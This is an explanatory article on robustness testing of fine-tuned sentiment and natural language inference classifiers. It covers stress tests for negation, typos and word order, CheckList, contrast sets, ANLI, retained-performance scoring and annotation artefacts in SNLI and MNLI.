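# Why fine-tuned sentiment and inference classifiers fail on negation, misspelling and word-order tests

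## The two tasks, and what a shifted test is meant to show

In sentiment classification and natural language inference (NLI), a program reads a short text and picks one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier decides whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. An NLI classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Since about 2018, most developers of both kinds have started with a language model trained on a large body of general text and trained it further on labelled examples. These classifiers often label 90% of test items correctly. Many do much worse when someone negates the text, misspells a word or reorders the sentence, which suggests that the high score measured something narrower than a grasp of the task.

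### One example of each

A film review contains the line "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise." Its correct label is negative, but "enhance" is a positive word, and only "won't" cancels it.

Each NLI example pairs a premise, which is taken as given, with a hypothesis to be judged against it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" to explain the three labels. "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it must be true if the premise is. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the premise leaves open whether the dogs are puppies and whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

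That last label assumes that both sentences describe the same dogs. Without this convention, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" do not contradict each other, because there may have been two boats. Bowman and colleagues dealt with most such cases by tying both sentences of a pair to one photograph.

### Where the examples come from

SST-2 is a dataset of sentences and phrases from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The reviewers were not writing with a classifier in mind. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, broke 11,855 sentences into 215,154 phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) adopted the version with only positive and negative labels in *GLUE*, a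 collection of language tasks that became a standard benchmark. They list 67,000 training items, but the treebank's own training split has only 6,920 positive and negative sentences, so most of the items are evidently phrases rather than full sentences.

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, the dataset that Bowman and colleagues built. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions, one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,000 pairs. Four more people then labelled each pair in a tenth of the dataset. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98 per cent of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58 per cent, so some of the "errors" a classifier makes on SNLI are on pairs that people also disagree about.

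MNLI uses nearly the same instructions but more varied premises. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, drew on ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, government documents and travel guides, and kept five of the ten out of the training data. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both datasets to evaluate large language models.

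In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset by asking writers to fool a strong model. Each writer received a short passage and a target label, submitted a hypothesis, and immediately saw the probability the model gave each label. The writer kept trying until the model got it wrong or the attempts ran out (five in the first round, ten in the two later ones). Other people checked the writer's label, and only confirmed model errors went into the test sets.

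### How a pretrained model becomes a classifier

In pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned mainly by guessing words that its trainers had blanked out. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, put its pretraining text at roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, has much the same design but was pretrained on more text. Both are encoders, which take in a whole text at once and turn it into a list of numbers. In fine-tuning, an engineer adds a small output layer with one score per label and continues training the network on labelled examples of a single task, adjusting the weights so that the right label's score rises.

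A function called softmax turns the classifier's scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. The most probable label is the classifier's answer, and that label's probability is its confidence. Neither kind of classifier has a label for input that isn't a sentence. For any string, a sentiment classifier must divide all the probability between positive and negative, and an NLI classifier must divide it among its three labels.

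Confidence is not a good guide to reliability either. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021), RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI got 87.3 per cent of the ordinary validation items right, but its average confidence was 98.3 per cent.

### What a same-source test set cannot show

Dataset builders usually collect one pool of examples and divide it at random into training and test sets. A rule that relies on an accidental pattern in the pool therefore works on both sets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons that can be told apart by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on both the training and the test pictures. A standard neural network learned the position rule. Pictures with the objects moved would have revealed this, but more test pictures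 from the same source would not, because all three rules give the same answers on them.

SNLI has similar gaps. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, note that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment pairs, in training or test data, but often occur in contradictions. Workers probably used "sleeping" so often because saying that someone in a busy scene is asleep is an easy way to write something false. In one of Bowman and colleagues' sample pairs, a man inspects a uniform, and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". A classifier can gain accuracy by answering "contradiction" whenever "sleeping" appears, without comparing the sentences. A surface feature that predicts the label without being the reason for it is called a shortcut.

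A shifted test uses out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data. The tester chooses the difference so that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. A classifier that fails is not following the intended rule, at least on those inputs. Passing is weaker evidence that it is following the rule. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tests, which are small edits that experts make by hand to existing test items. These edits can show that a classifier has put the boundary between labels in the wrong place, but they cannot prove that the boundary is correct, because nobody can label every input near the original item.

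### New domains, edited inputs and hard examples

Moving a classifier from film reviews to product reviews changes the vocabulary, length and topic, but the inputs are still text that people wrote for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues built several tests of this kind, for instance by training on SST-2 and testing on the longer amateur reviews of IMDb, or by training on one category of Amazon product reviews and testing on another. Sometimes accuracy changes little. A BERT classifier that they trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4 per cent on more telephone conversations, 82.3 on letters and 80.8 on face-to-face talk. But the drop can be large. ESIM, an older network, scored 86.7 per cent on SNLI when Williams and colleagues trained it on SNLI, and 60.7 when they trained it on MNLI.

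An edited test takes existing items and changes one thing in each. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), for example, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues swapped letters within a word or added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. Such a test is the better tool for diagnosis because the original and edited items differ in one known way, but it can't measure the error rate on real traffic. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred natural shifts partly for that reason, arguing that adversarial examples often have little to do with real-world performance. Their objection seems right for edits that an algorithm found by searching for ways to break one particular model, but it is much weaker for typos and negation, which are common in everyday writing.

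Examples written to be hard, as in ANLI, produce the largest drops in accuracy, and these need the most careful interpretation. RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI scored 92.6 per cent on SNLI and 31.1 per cent on ANLI, slightly below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. But the test sets contain only items that some model got wrong. BERT scores zero on the first round because that round contains only items BERT got wrong. RoBERTa trained on the same data scores 47.6 per cent on it, so part of the difficulty was specific to BERT. Gardner and colleagues avoid this bias by keeping models out of the writing process. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce it by having people write later rounds against a changing set of RoBERTa models. Those models still scored only about 20 per cent on the resulting items, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign of weaknesses shared by the whole class of models.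 An ANLI score can help to rank classifiers, but it is a poor guide to how often one will err on incoming text.

### What should happen after an edit

What counts as the right response to an edit depends on what the edit does to the right label. A meaning-preserving edit leaves the label as it was, a meaning-changing edit alters it in a known way, and after a meaning-destroying edit no label is right any more. One sentence can go through all three:

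| Edit | Sentence | Right label | Sound behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | This film is clever, not dull. | positive | answers "positive" |
| Meaning-preserving: swap two letters | This flim is clever, not dull. | positive | keeps its answer |
| Meaning-changing: exchange the adjectives | This film is dull, not clever. | negative | switches to "negative" |
| Meaning-destroying: sort the words alphabetically | clever dull film is not this | none | loses its confidence |

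The sorted string could also have come from "This film is dull, not clever". A classifier that labels it positive with 99 per cent confidence matches the label of the original, but the string doesn't contain enough information to determine that label.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the expectations for preserving and changing edits into routine checks as part of CheckList, a testing method borrowed from software engineering. An invariance test passes if the prediction stays the same after a harmless edit. A directional test passes if the prediction changes in the expected direction, or at least does not change in the wrong one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline must not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both tests compare two predictions, so they can run on unlabelled text. However, a classifier that makes the same wrong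 prediction before and after a typo passes the invariance test. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same kinds of test to language models that receive their task in a prompt.

When a sentence is negated, a test can sometimes specify only the direction in which the predicted sentiment should move. As Socher and colleagues point out, "The movie was not terrible" means that the film was less bad than a terrible one, not that it was good. A test that requires the label "positive" there will count sensible answers as errors. The effect of changing a word also depends on the task. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" and a hypothesis proposing outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" would alter the mood of the premise, but the premise would still entail the hypothesis because the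 entailment depends on the second clause.

Gupta and colleagues expect a model's agreement with its original prediction to fall to chance when the text is destroyed, and its confidence to fall towards one divided by the number of labels. But when they sorted the words of MNLI hypotheses alphabetically, RoBERTa kept its prediction in 79 per cent of cases, at an average confidence of about 95 per cent. When they sorted the review about the by-the-numbers effort, RoBERTa's confidence in "negative" went from 99.96 to 99.92 per cent. Crowd workers had judged 94 per cent of a sample of sorted sentences meaningless, but they did not have to guess the label, and a person who sees "boring" in a scrambled review might guess it correctly too. A confident correct answer on scrambled text is therefore a reason for suspicion, and a stronger one for NLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate,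 than for a review that contains a strongly negative adjective.

Chen and colleagues call an input fickle if a small edit changes the prediction but not the true label, and obstinate if the edit changes the true label but not the prediction. They show both faults in one BERT classifier. It correctly found that a premise about employers who are still driving entails "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters." After synonym substitutions, it switched to neutral with 94.7 per cent confidence, though one substitution replaced "continued" with "incessant", which is not a real synonym. When "employee" replaced "Employers" in the hypothesis, it still predicted entailment with 99.5 per cent confidence.

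Typos and rewording reveal when a classifier overreacts to changes in its input. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) reports that strong NLI models changed their predictions to contradictory ones after slight rephrasing, a fault that their benchmark accuracy did not reveal. Scrambled word order usually reveals the opposite fault, in which the prediction stays the same even though the text no longer supports it.

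A tester needs both tests that preserve meaning and tests that change it, because fixing one fault can worsen the other. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with random synonym substitutions. The success rate of synonym attacks then fell from 31 to 10 per cent, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56 to 67 per cent. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points, so a team that ran only meaning-preserving tests would have considered the training a success.

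## Building a stress-test suite and checking its labels

A stress test isolates one difficulty, usually by editing examples according to a rule. The rule produces thousands of labeled items with almost no effort, but nobody knows how many of the labels are wrong unless someone reads a sample.

### Choosing what to test

The NLI tests of Naik and colleagues are a good model because they began with a classifier's mistakes. The classifier was a stack of recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, and it was the best of its type on MNLI in 2017. Naik and colleagues read 100 of its errors on genres found in the training data and another 100 on genres that were not.

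Word overlap caused 29 per cent of the first hundred errors. The classifier answered "entailment" when the two sentences shared many words, or "neutral" when an entailed hypothesis shared few. In another 13 per cent, it wrongly answered "contradiction" because of a word such as "no" or "not". Missing world knowledge accounted for 12 per cent, ambiguity for 6, antonyms for 5, numbers for 4, very long premises for 3, and faulty grammar or spelling for 3. The remaining 26 per cent had no visible cause. The proportions were similar in the other hundred errors, with 28 per cent for word overlap and 12 for negation.

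Naik and colleagues then built tests for six of these groups, which cover a little over half of the errors. They left out ambiguity, because people could not settle those cases either, and world knowledge, because no simple rule generates such examples. A sample of 100 is enough to decide which tests to build but not to rank the rarer causes. A share of 13 per cent could easily be 8 or 20 in the full set of errors, and the difference between 3 and 5 per cent could be due to chance. The tests also reflect the weaknesses of the one system whose errors they were based on, so a tester with a different classifier should read that classifier's errors first.

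### Competence, distraction and noise

Two of the tests require knowledge, and Naik and colleagues call them competence tests. For the antonymy test, a program takes a sentence from MNLI, replaces one noun or adjective with an antonym from the dictionary database WordNet, and pairs the original with the altered sentence. The label is always contradiction. This gave 1,561 pairs from the genres in the training data.

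For numerical reasoning, the premises come from algebra problems. One premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and the program produces the entailed hypothesis that he has less than 750 pounds. Swapping the two sentences gives a neutral pair, because someone with less than 750 pounds may or may not have 350. Changing the number without adding "less than" or "more than" gives a contradiction. The full set has 7,596 pairs.

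The distraction tests add a clause that should make no difference:

| Test | Words added | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" | end of the hypothesis |
| Negation | "and false is not true" | end of the hypothesis |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true", five times | end of the premise |

Adding a tautology T, a statement that is true in every possible situation, to the premise p or the hypothesis h should not change the label. "p and T" is true in exactly the situations in which p is true, so it entails, contradicts or leaves open the same hypotheses as p. Likewise, "h and T" is true in exactly the situations in which h is true, so the premise has the same relation to both. For example, "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" should get the same label with or without its last five words.

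The noise test misspells one word of the hypothesis, either by swapping two adjacent letters ("teh") or by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

### What people said about the labels

The logic of the tautologies is sound, but MNLI labels reflect what people think a sentence implies, and people expect a clause to serve a purpose, so an added tautology may change their judgment. The antonym rule is even less reliable. In an example from Naik and colleagues, changing the last word of a remark from "yes" to "no" does not produce a contradiction.

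They therefore showed samples to three annotators. At least two of the three agreed with the automatic label on 86 of 100 antonym pairs and 91 of 100 numerical pairs. For the distraction tests, they report 91 per cent agreement on word overlap and 85 per cent on length mismatch. They report no agreement figure for the negation or spelling sets.

The negation clause has the same form as the word-overlap clause, so the 91 per cent lends some support to the negation labels. But "false is not true" is harder to read than "true is true", and a reader who misreads it may label the pair differently. A misspelling usually leaves the label correct, though one wrong keystroke can turn "cat" into "car", and swapping two letters can turn "from" into "form". Checking a hundred items from each set would have taken an hour or two and settled both questions.

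Agreement figures also need a baseline, because people disagree about unedited NLI pairs too. Naik and colleagues point out that agreement on their distraction tests is close to agreement on MNLI itself. A cleaner check would have the same annotators label the edited and unedited versions of a pair at different times, to measure how much disagreement the edit added.

### The scores in 2018 and 2020

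Naik and colleagues tested four competitive systems and two simple baselines. All but one are BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read the sentence in both directions; the other adds up word vectors and ignores word order. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran the same test files on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a pretrained model of the same generation. The table gives accuracy in per cent for genres that occur in the training data (the numerical test has no such division).

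| System | Unedited MNLI | Antonymy | Numerical | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Gated-attention BiLSTM | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| BiLSTM with inner attention | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
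| Plain BiLSTM (baseline) | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Sum of word vectors (baseline) | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |

Pretraining helped most with antonyms, numbers and long premises. The older systems had mostly learned antonyms pair by pair. The antonyms had appeared in a contradiction in the training data in 90 per cent of the cases that both the best and the worst of the four competitive systems on the antonym test got right, and in 57 per cent of the cases that both got wrong. BERT and related models were trained on far more text and did not depend on MNLI for their vocabulary.

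The clauses added to the hypothesis still lowered the newer models' scores by 18 to 31 points. A single misspelling lowered them by 5 to 7 points, but that is a mild test. When Aspillaga and colleagues swapped two letters in every word of the passages in a question-answering test, RoBERTa's share of exact answers fell from 85.8 to 46.1 per cent.

### Retained performance

Comparing these drops directly is awkward, because a classifier that starts at 90 per cent has further to fall than one that starts at 64. Guessing among three labels also yields about 33 per cent, and no edit can destroy that part of the score. Retained performance, R, allows for both:

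R = 100 × (edited accuracy − chance) / (clean accuracy − chance)

R is 100 when the edit does no harm and 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing. The stacked BiLSTM, the strongest of the 2018 systems on unedited text, scored 74.2 per cent on that text and 39.5 per cent on the negation test. Chance is 33.3 per cent, so R for negation is 6.2 / 40.9, or about 15 per cent. The system scored 51.1 per cent on misspelled text, which gives an R of 17.8 / 40.9, or about 44 per cent. Guessing alone would score 33.3 of the 39.5 points on the negation test, so it is misleading to express the drop as 46.8 per cent of the clean score, as Aspillaga and colleagues do, because that suggests about half the ability survived.

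The measure also changes the comparison between older and newer models. On the negation test, RoBERTa retained 45 per cent of its above-chance accuracy, BERT 46 and XLNet 48, while the plain BiLSTM from 2018 retained 49. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that the newer models are more robust, which is true of raw accuracy. The newer models do better on the edited items because they do better on MNLI generally, but the added clause takes away about the same fraction of above-chance accuracy from both generations. On the length test the newer models did improve by this measure, with an R of about 96 for all three against 75 for the best of the older systems.

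R also has weaknesses. Its value depends on the accuracy treated as chance. The most common label makes up 35.4 per cent of the MNLI items, and using that figure instead of 33.3 reduces the stacked BiLSTM's negation score from 15 to 11. One argument for the higher baseline is that Aspillaga and colleagues found that the three newer models fell to about that level, 35.2 to 35.5 per cent, without the premise.

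R is also unstable when clean accuracy is low. For a classifier that scores 43 per cent on a hard dataset such as ANLI, the denominator is only ten points, so one point of sampling error in the edited score moves R by ten. R is also ambiguous when the edit is not precisely defined. The spelling scores in the table exactly match a column in the appendix of Naik and colleagues that covers only misspelled nouns and adjectives. When they swapped letters in any word of the hypothesis, the stacked BiLSTM scored 43.0, which gives an R of 24 instead of 44. The other systems scored almost the same on both versions.

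### When an edit pushes every answer the same way

An edit can sharply lower a classifier's accuracy without affecting its ability to tell pairs apart. Suppose an added clause raises the "neutral" score by the same large amount in every pair. The classifier then answers "neutral" every time, so its accuracy on a balanced set falls to 33.3 per cent and R falls to zero. Yet its entailment score is still higher for true entailments than for other pairs. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this classifier from one whose scores no longer depend on how the sentences are related.

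In the stress tests, false "neutral" answers made up 33 per cent of the gated-attention system's errors on unedited text and 85 per cent on the word-overlap test. On the negation test, Aspillaga and colleagues report that BERT and XLNet mostly mistook entailment for neutral (93 and 91 per cent, apparently of all errors), while RoBERTa mostly mistook neutral for entailment (85 per cent). The three models' accuracies are within three points of each other, so comparing them would not reveal that the clause added in the negation test pushed RoBERTa in the opposite direction.

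A confusion matrix counts every combination of correct and predicted label, so it shows whether a classifier favors one label. Naik and colleagues publish theirs on the project's web page, along with the test files and a script that scores a classifier on all of them.

Recentring goes further by removing the classifier's bias toward certain labels. The tester estimates the probability the classifier gives each label when the input contains no evidence, then divides each label's probability by that estimate. For example, if the estimates are 0.60 for neutral, 0.25 for entailment and 0.15 for contradiction, and a test pair gets 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the raw answer is neutral. Division gives 0.83, 1.60 and 0.67, so the answer becomes entailment, because 0.40 is well above the estimate of 0.25 for that label.

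The technique comes from work on prompted language models. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that these models favour answers that are common among the prompt's examples or appear near its end. It measured this bias using an input with no content, such as "N/A", and corrected for it. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead used random words from the unlabelled test texts, enough to match the average text length, and averaged the result over repeated draws. Because the words come from the test domain, the estimate includes any bias caused by the domain's vocabulary. For a stress test, the random text should also contain the added clause, or the estimate will not include the effect of adding it.

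Averaging over the test items themselves is simpler but needs roughly balanced labels. Every label in the antonymy test is contradiction, so a classifier that always gave that answer would score 100 per cent, and recentring on the test items would wrongly treat its correct answers as bias.

Both scores are worth reporting. Users receive the raw answers, so a classifier that calls everything neutral after an edit is broken for them, even if its class scores still carry information about the correct label. The recentred score helps with the repair because it distinguishes a shifted threshold from lost information, which is much harder to fix. It also matters when comparing published results. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports the share of above-chance MNLI accuracy that large models keep when the text is corrupted: 56 per cent for GPT-4o, 49 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 36 for Mistral Large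 3. It notes that Mistral's figure is based on raw answers, so part of the gap between Mistral and the other two may come from the scoring.

### Sentiment tests from templates

No logical rule determines the sentiment label of an edited sentence, and the available methods depend more on people. CheckList, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, adds minimum functionality tests to the invariance and directional tests. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels that any competent classifier should get right. The tester makes a grid with capabilities (vocabulary, negation, names, changes over time) as rows and the three kinds of test as columns, and tries to fill each cell.

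Templates make it quick to write test sentences. Filling "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" from lists of negations, positive verbs and nouns gives "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences, all with negative sentiment. A language model can suggest words for the gaps, and the tester keeps the suitable ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests in late 2019 on the commercial services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. The table shows how often each failed, in per cent:

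| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion: "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
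| Negated positive with words in between: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Question answered "no": "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

Failure rates depend on the scoring rules. SST-2 has no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a positive probability between one third and two thirds as neutral. BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned without neutral examples and fail the negated neutral test almost completely, so their result on that test doesn't measure how well they handle negation. The tests accept either "positive" or "neutral" for negated negatives. An invariance test counts as failed only if the label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1.

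The failures on the remaining negation rows are hard to explain away, yet the models did much better on ordinary test data. About 18 per cent of the SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation, and on these BERT scored 91.5 per cent and RoBERTa 93.9. Film reviewers seldom separate "wouldn't say" from "great" with an unrelated remark, such as the templates' one about Tuesday. The template results show that the classifiers lack a general rule for negation, but the validation results show that they can classify most negated sentences in film reviews without one. A tester has to decide which result matters more for the text the classifier will receive.

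CheckList also helped people who already tested carefully. Microsoft's sentiment team spent about five hours with it, thought up roughly 30 tests and found many bugs they had not known about. In a separate study, 18 practitioners had two hours each to test a BERT classifier for duplicate questions. Those without CheckList wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 serious bugs on average, while those with its list of capabilities and its templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 serious bugs.

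### Sentiment tests from real text

Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, collected difficult sentences instead of writing them. They trained four kinds of classifier, from a simple word counter to BERT, on six datasets of reviews, tweets, blog posts and news, and kept the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong. They then read these sentences and removed 277, about a quarter, because the labels were clearly wrong. That left 836 for the challenge set.

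Barnes and colleagues marked the causes of difficulty by hand. Mixed opinions came up 185 times, non-standard spelling 180 times and negation 97 times. To see what made negation hard, they compared 100 negated sentences that classifiers got right with 100 that they got wrong. The distance between the negation and the opinion word hardly differed (2.5 words against 2.7). But the negation did not apply to the opinion in 80 per cent of the correct cases, compared with 25 per cent of the incorrect ones. They infer that classifiers learn to ignore most negations, which gives the right answer when the negation does not affect the opinion.

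The set is useful for finding the causes of errors but measures progress poorly. When Barnes and colleagues trained BERT on the labelled phrases of the film-review treebank as well as its sentences, accuracy on the challenge sentences with negation rose from 23.9 to 38.6 per cent. However, the sentence-trained model scores zero by construction on the 361 challenge sentences taken from that treebank, as they note, so any differently trained model would have looked better on them. On the treebank's ordinary test set, which has five grades of sentiment, accuracy rose from 53.0 to 55.1 per cent.

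Contrast sets avoid this selection effect. Gardner and colleagues had researchers edit 488 IMDb reviews by hand to reverse their sentiment. In one review, the researchers changed "the premise is promising" to "the premise is perfect" and rewrote a passage about failed jokes to say that they connected with the audience. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8 per cent on the original reviews to 84.2 per cent on the edited ones. People who had not written the edits scored 94.3 per cent on the originals and 93.9 per cent on the edited versions, so the edited reviews were about as easy for people to classify.

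Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier gets every version right. BERT's consistency on IMDb was 77.8 per cent, so it made at least one error in about 22 per cent of pairs. It missed about 6 per cent of the original reviews and 16 per cent of the edited ones, which also add up to 22 per cent, so it must have got both versions wrong in very few pairs. In nearly every pair where it failed, it gave the same answer to two reviews with opposite meanings.

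Gardner and colleagues argue that people have to make the label-changing edits by hand, because a program that could reliably reverse the sentiment of any review would already have solved the task. For most of their datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or about a working week for 1,000 items.

### A negation score of 28.5 per cent

A recent example shows how much stress-test results depend on the labels. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, after fine-tuning on SST-2. They edited each of about 200 short reviews in four ways. The classifier kept its label for 100 per cent of synonym replacements, 98.5 per cent of typos and 96.5 per cent of reorderings. When they inserted a negation, it changed its label only 28.5 per cent of the time. They conclude that the classifier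 has serious trouble with negation.

Typos changed the labels of three of the 200 reviews and reordering changed seven, too few to show which edit affects the classifier more. Karanam and Bhargav nevertheless describe the classifier as robust to reordering and sensitive to typos, although it scored lower on reordering. The reordering was also slight. Their published examples swap two neighbouring words ("seems it like"), so the test provides little evidence about sentences in a thoroughly different order. The synonyms came from a fixed word list, so if few reviews contained a listed word, most "edited" reviews were identical to the originals and a perfect score was likely.

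A more serious problem with the negation score is that it assumes every inserted "not" reversed the sentiment. Karanam and Bhargav inserted the word with a template and report no check of the results. One of their examples reads "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which is ungrammatical and has no clear sentiment. Another changes "a bad thing" to "a not bad thing" before a long complaint about a film's lack of substance. The classifier changed its answer from negative to positive in both cases, which is a success by their own definition, but their table lists both as failures. A reader could also take their illustration, "The movie was not good and entertaining", to mean that the film was entertaining but not good.

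Bad labels could explain part of the low score, but probably not all of it. Suppose the classifier gets about 90 per cent of genuine reversals right and never changes its answer otherwise. It would then score 28.5 per cent if only about 32 per cent of the insertions were genuine reversals. The other 68 per cent would be failed edits, which is a very high rate even for a crude template, so the classifier probably does have a weakness. But if half the insertions worked, its success rate on those could be as high as 57 per cent, twice the published figure. The 28.5 per cent is therefore not a sound basis for comparing the classifier with another or for deciding to retrain it.

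*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) shows the remedy at the same scale. Negation, deletion and synonym edits can change a sentence's meaning unexpectedly, so people corrected the labels on these samples and discarded bad ones until 200 remained for each dataset. At a minute or more per sentence, one person could do this in less than a week.

### How a suite misleads

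Wrong labels lower the score that a perfect classifier can get. If 14 per cent of the antonym pairs are not really contradictions, a perfect classifier scores about 86 per cent, and XLNet's 74.7 is only about 11 points below that. Barnes and colleagues also found that wrong labels are more common among the items that good classifiers fail, so a tester with little time should check those items first. The tester should also check a smaller sample of the items that the classifier passed. Otherwise corrections can only raise the score, and wrong labels that match the classifier's mistakes stay in the suite.

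Unnatural text can cause failures that no user will see. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times. Adding it once lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose with each further repetition and was almost back to the unedited level at five. If irrelevant clauses in general caused the errors, five should lower accuracy at least as much as one. Perhaps XLNet processes a single added clause as part of the claim but mostly ignores five in a row. Either way, the 20-point drop is weak evidence of how XLNet performs on ordinary text.

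Templates produce many sentences but few constructions. Practitioners who used CheckList's templates wrote 198 cases per test, while those without them wrote 7. The varied words expose more bugs, but all 198 cases share one sentence pattern. RoBERTa failed 7 per cent of the sentences ending in "but it wasn't" and 55 per cent of the questions answered with "No", so either test alone would have been misleading about how it handles negation. Tests this narrow are also poor training data, since a BiLSTM that Naik and colleagues trained on one tautology failed on another.

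A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. The "not" in "and false is not true" doesn't affect the right label, so a classifier that ignored every negation would pass the negation test. The test measures whether the added words distract the classifier, and even that distraction may have little to do with "not". Naik and colleagues expected the added "not" to cause more false "contradiction" answers, because negation words had done so in their hand analysis. False "neutral" answers increased instead, while false "contradiction" answers did not. They suspect that the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. To find out whether a classifier understands negation, a tester needs pairs in which adding or removing "not" changes the right answer.

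## Finding the shortcuts in the training data

The phrase "and false is not true" probably misleads NLI classifiers partly because words such as "not" are correlated with a particular label in their training data. Crowd workers were asked to write a hypothesis for each label in SNLI and MNLI, and many of them used the same strategy for a given label.

### How writers give the label away

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows three such routes in one set of SNLI examples. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". For the entailment, the worker made the scene vaguer and wrote that at least three people are on the dock. For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a motive, writing that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family. For the contradiction, the worker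 added "not" and wrote that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

Each hypothesis is a sensible answer to the instructions, but when thousands of workers use the same tricks, vague numbers, motives and negations predict the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. The SNLI guidelines may have encouraged some of them. Their example about two dogs in a field has an entailment that mentions "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI. Purpose clauses, like the example's "to catch a stick", are typical of neutral hypotheses.

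"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are typical of contradictions because writers can use them to contradict almost any scene. "Naked" contradicts any description of clothing, and "cat" is probably common in contradictions because many of the photographs show dogs. Length is also a clue to the label, because inventing a detail to make a hypothesis neutral takes extra words. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words, while 60 per cent of entailments have 7 or fewer.

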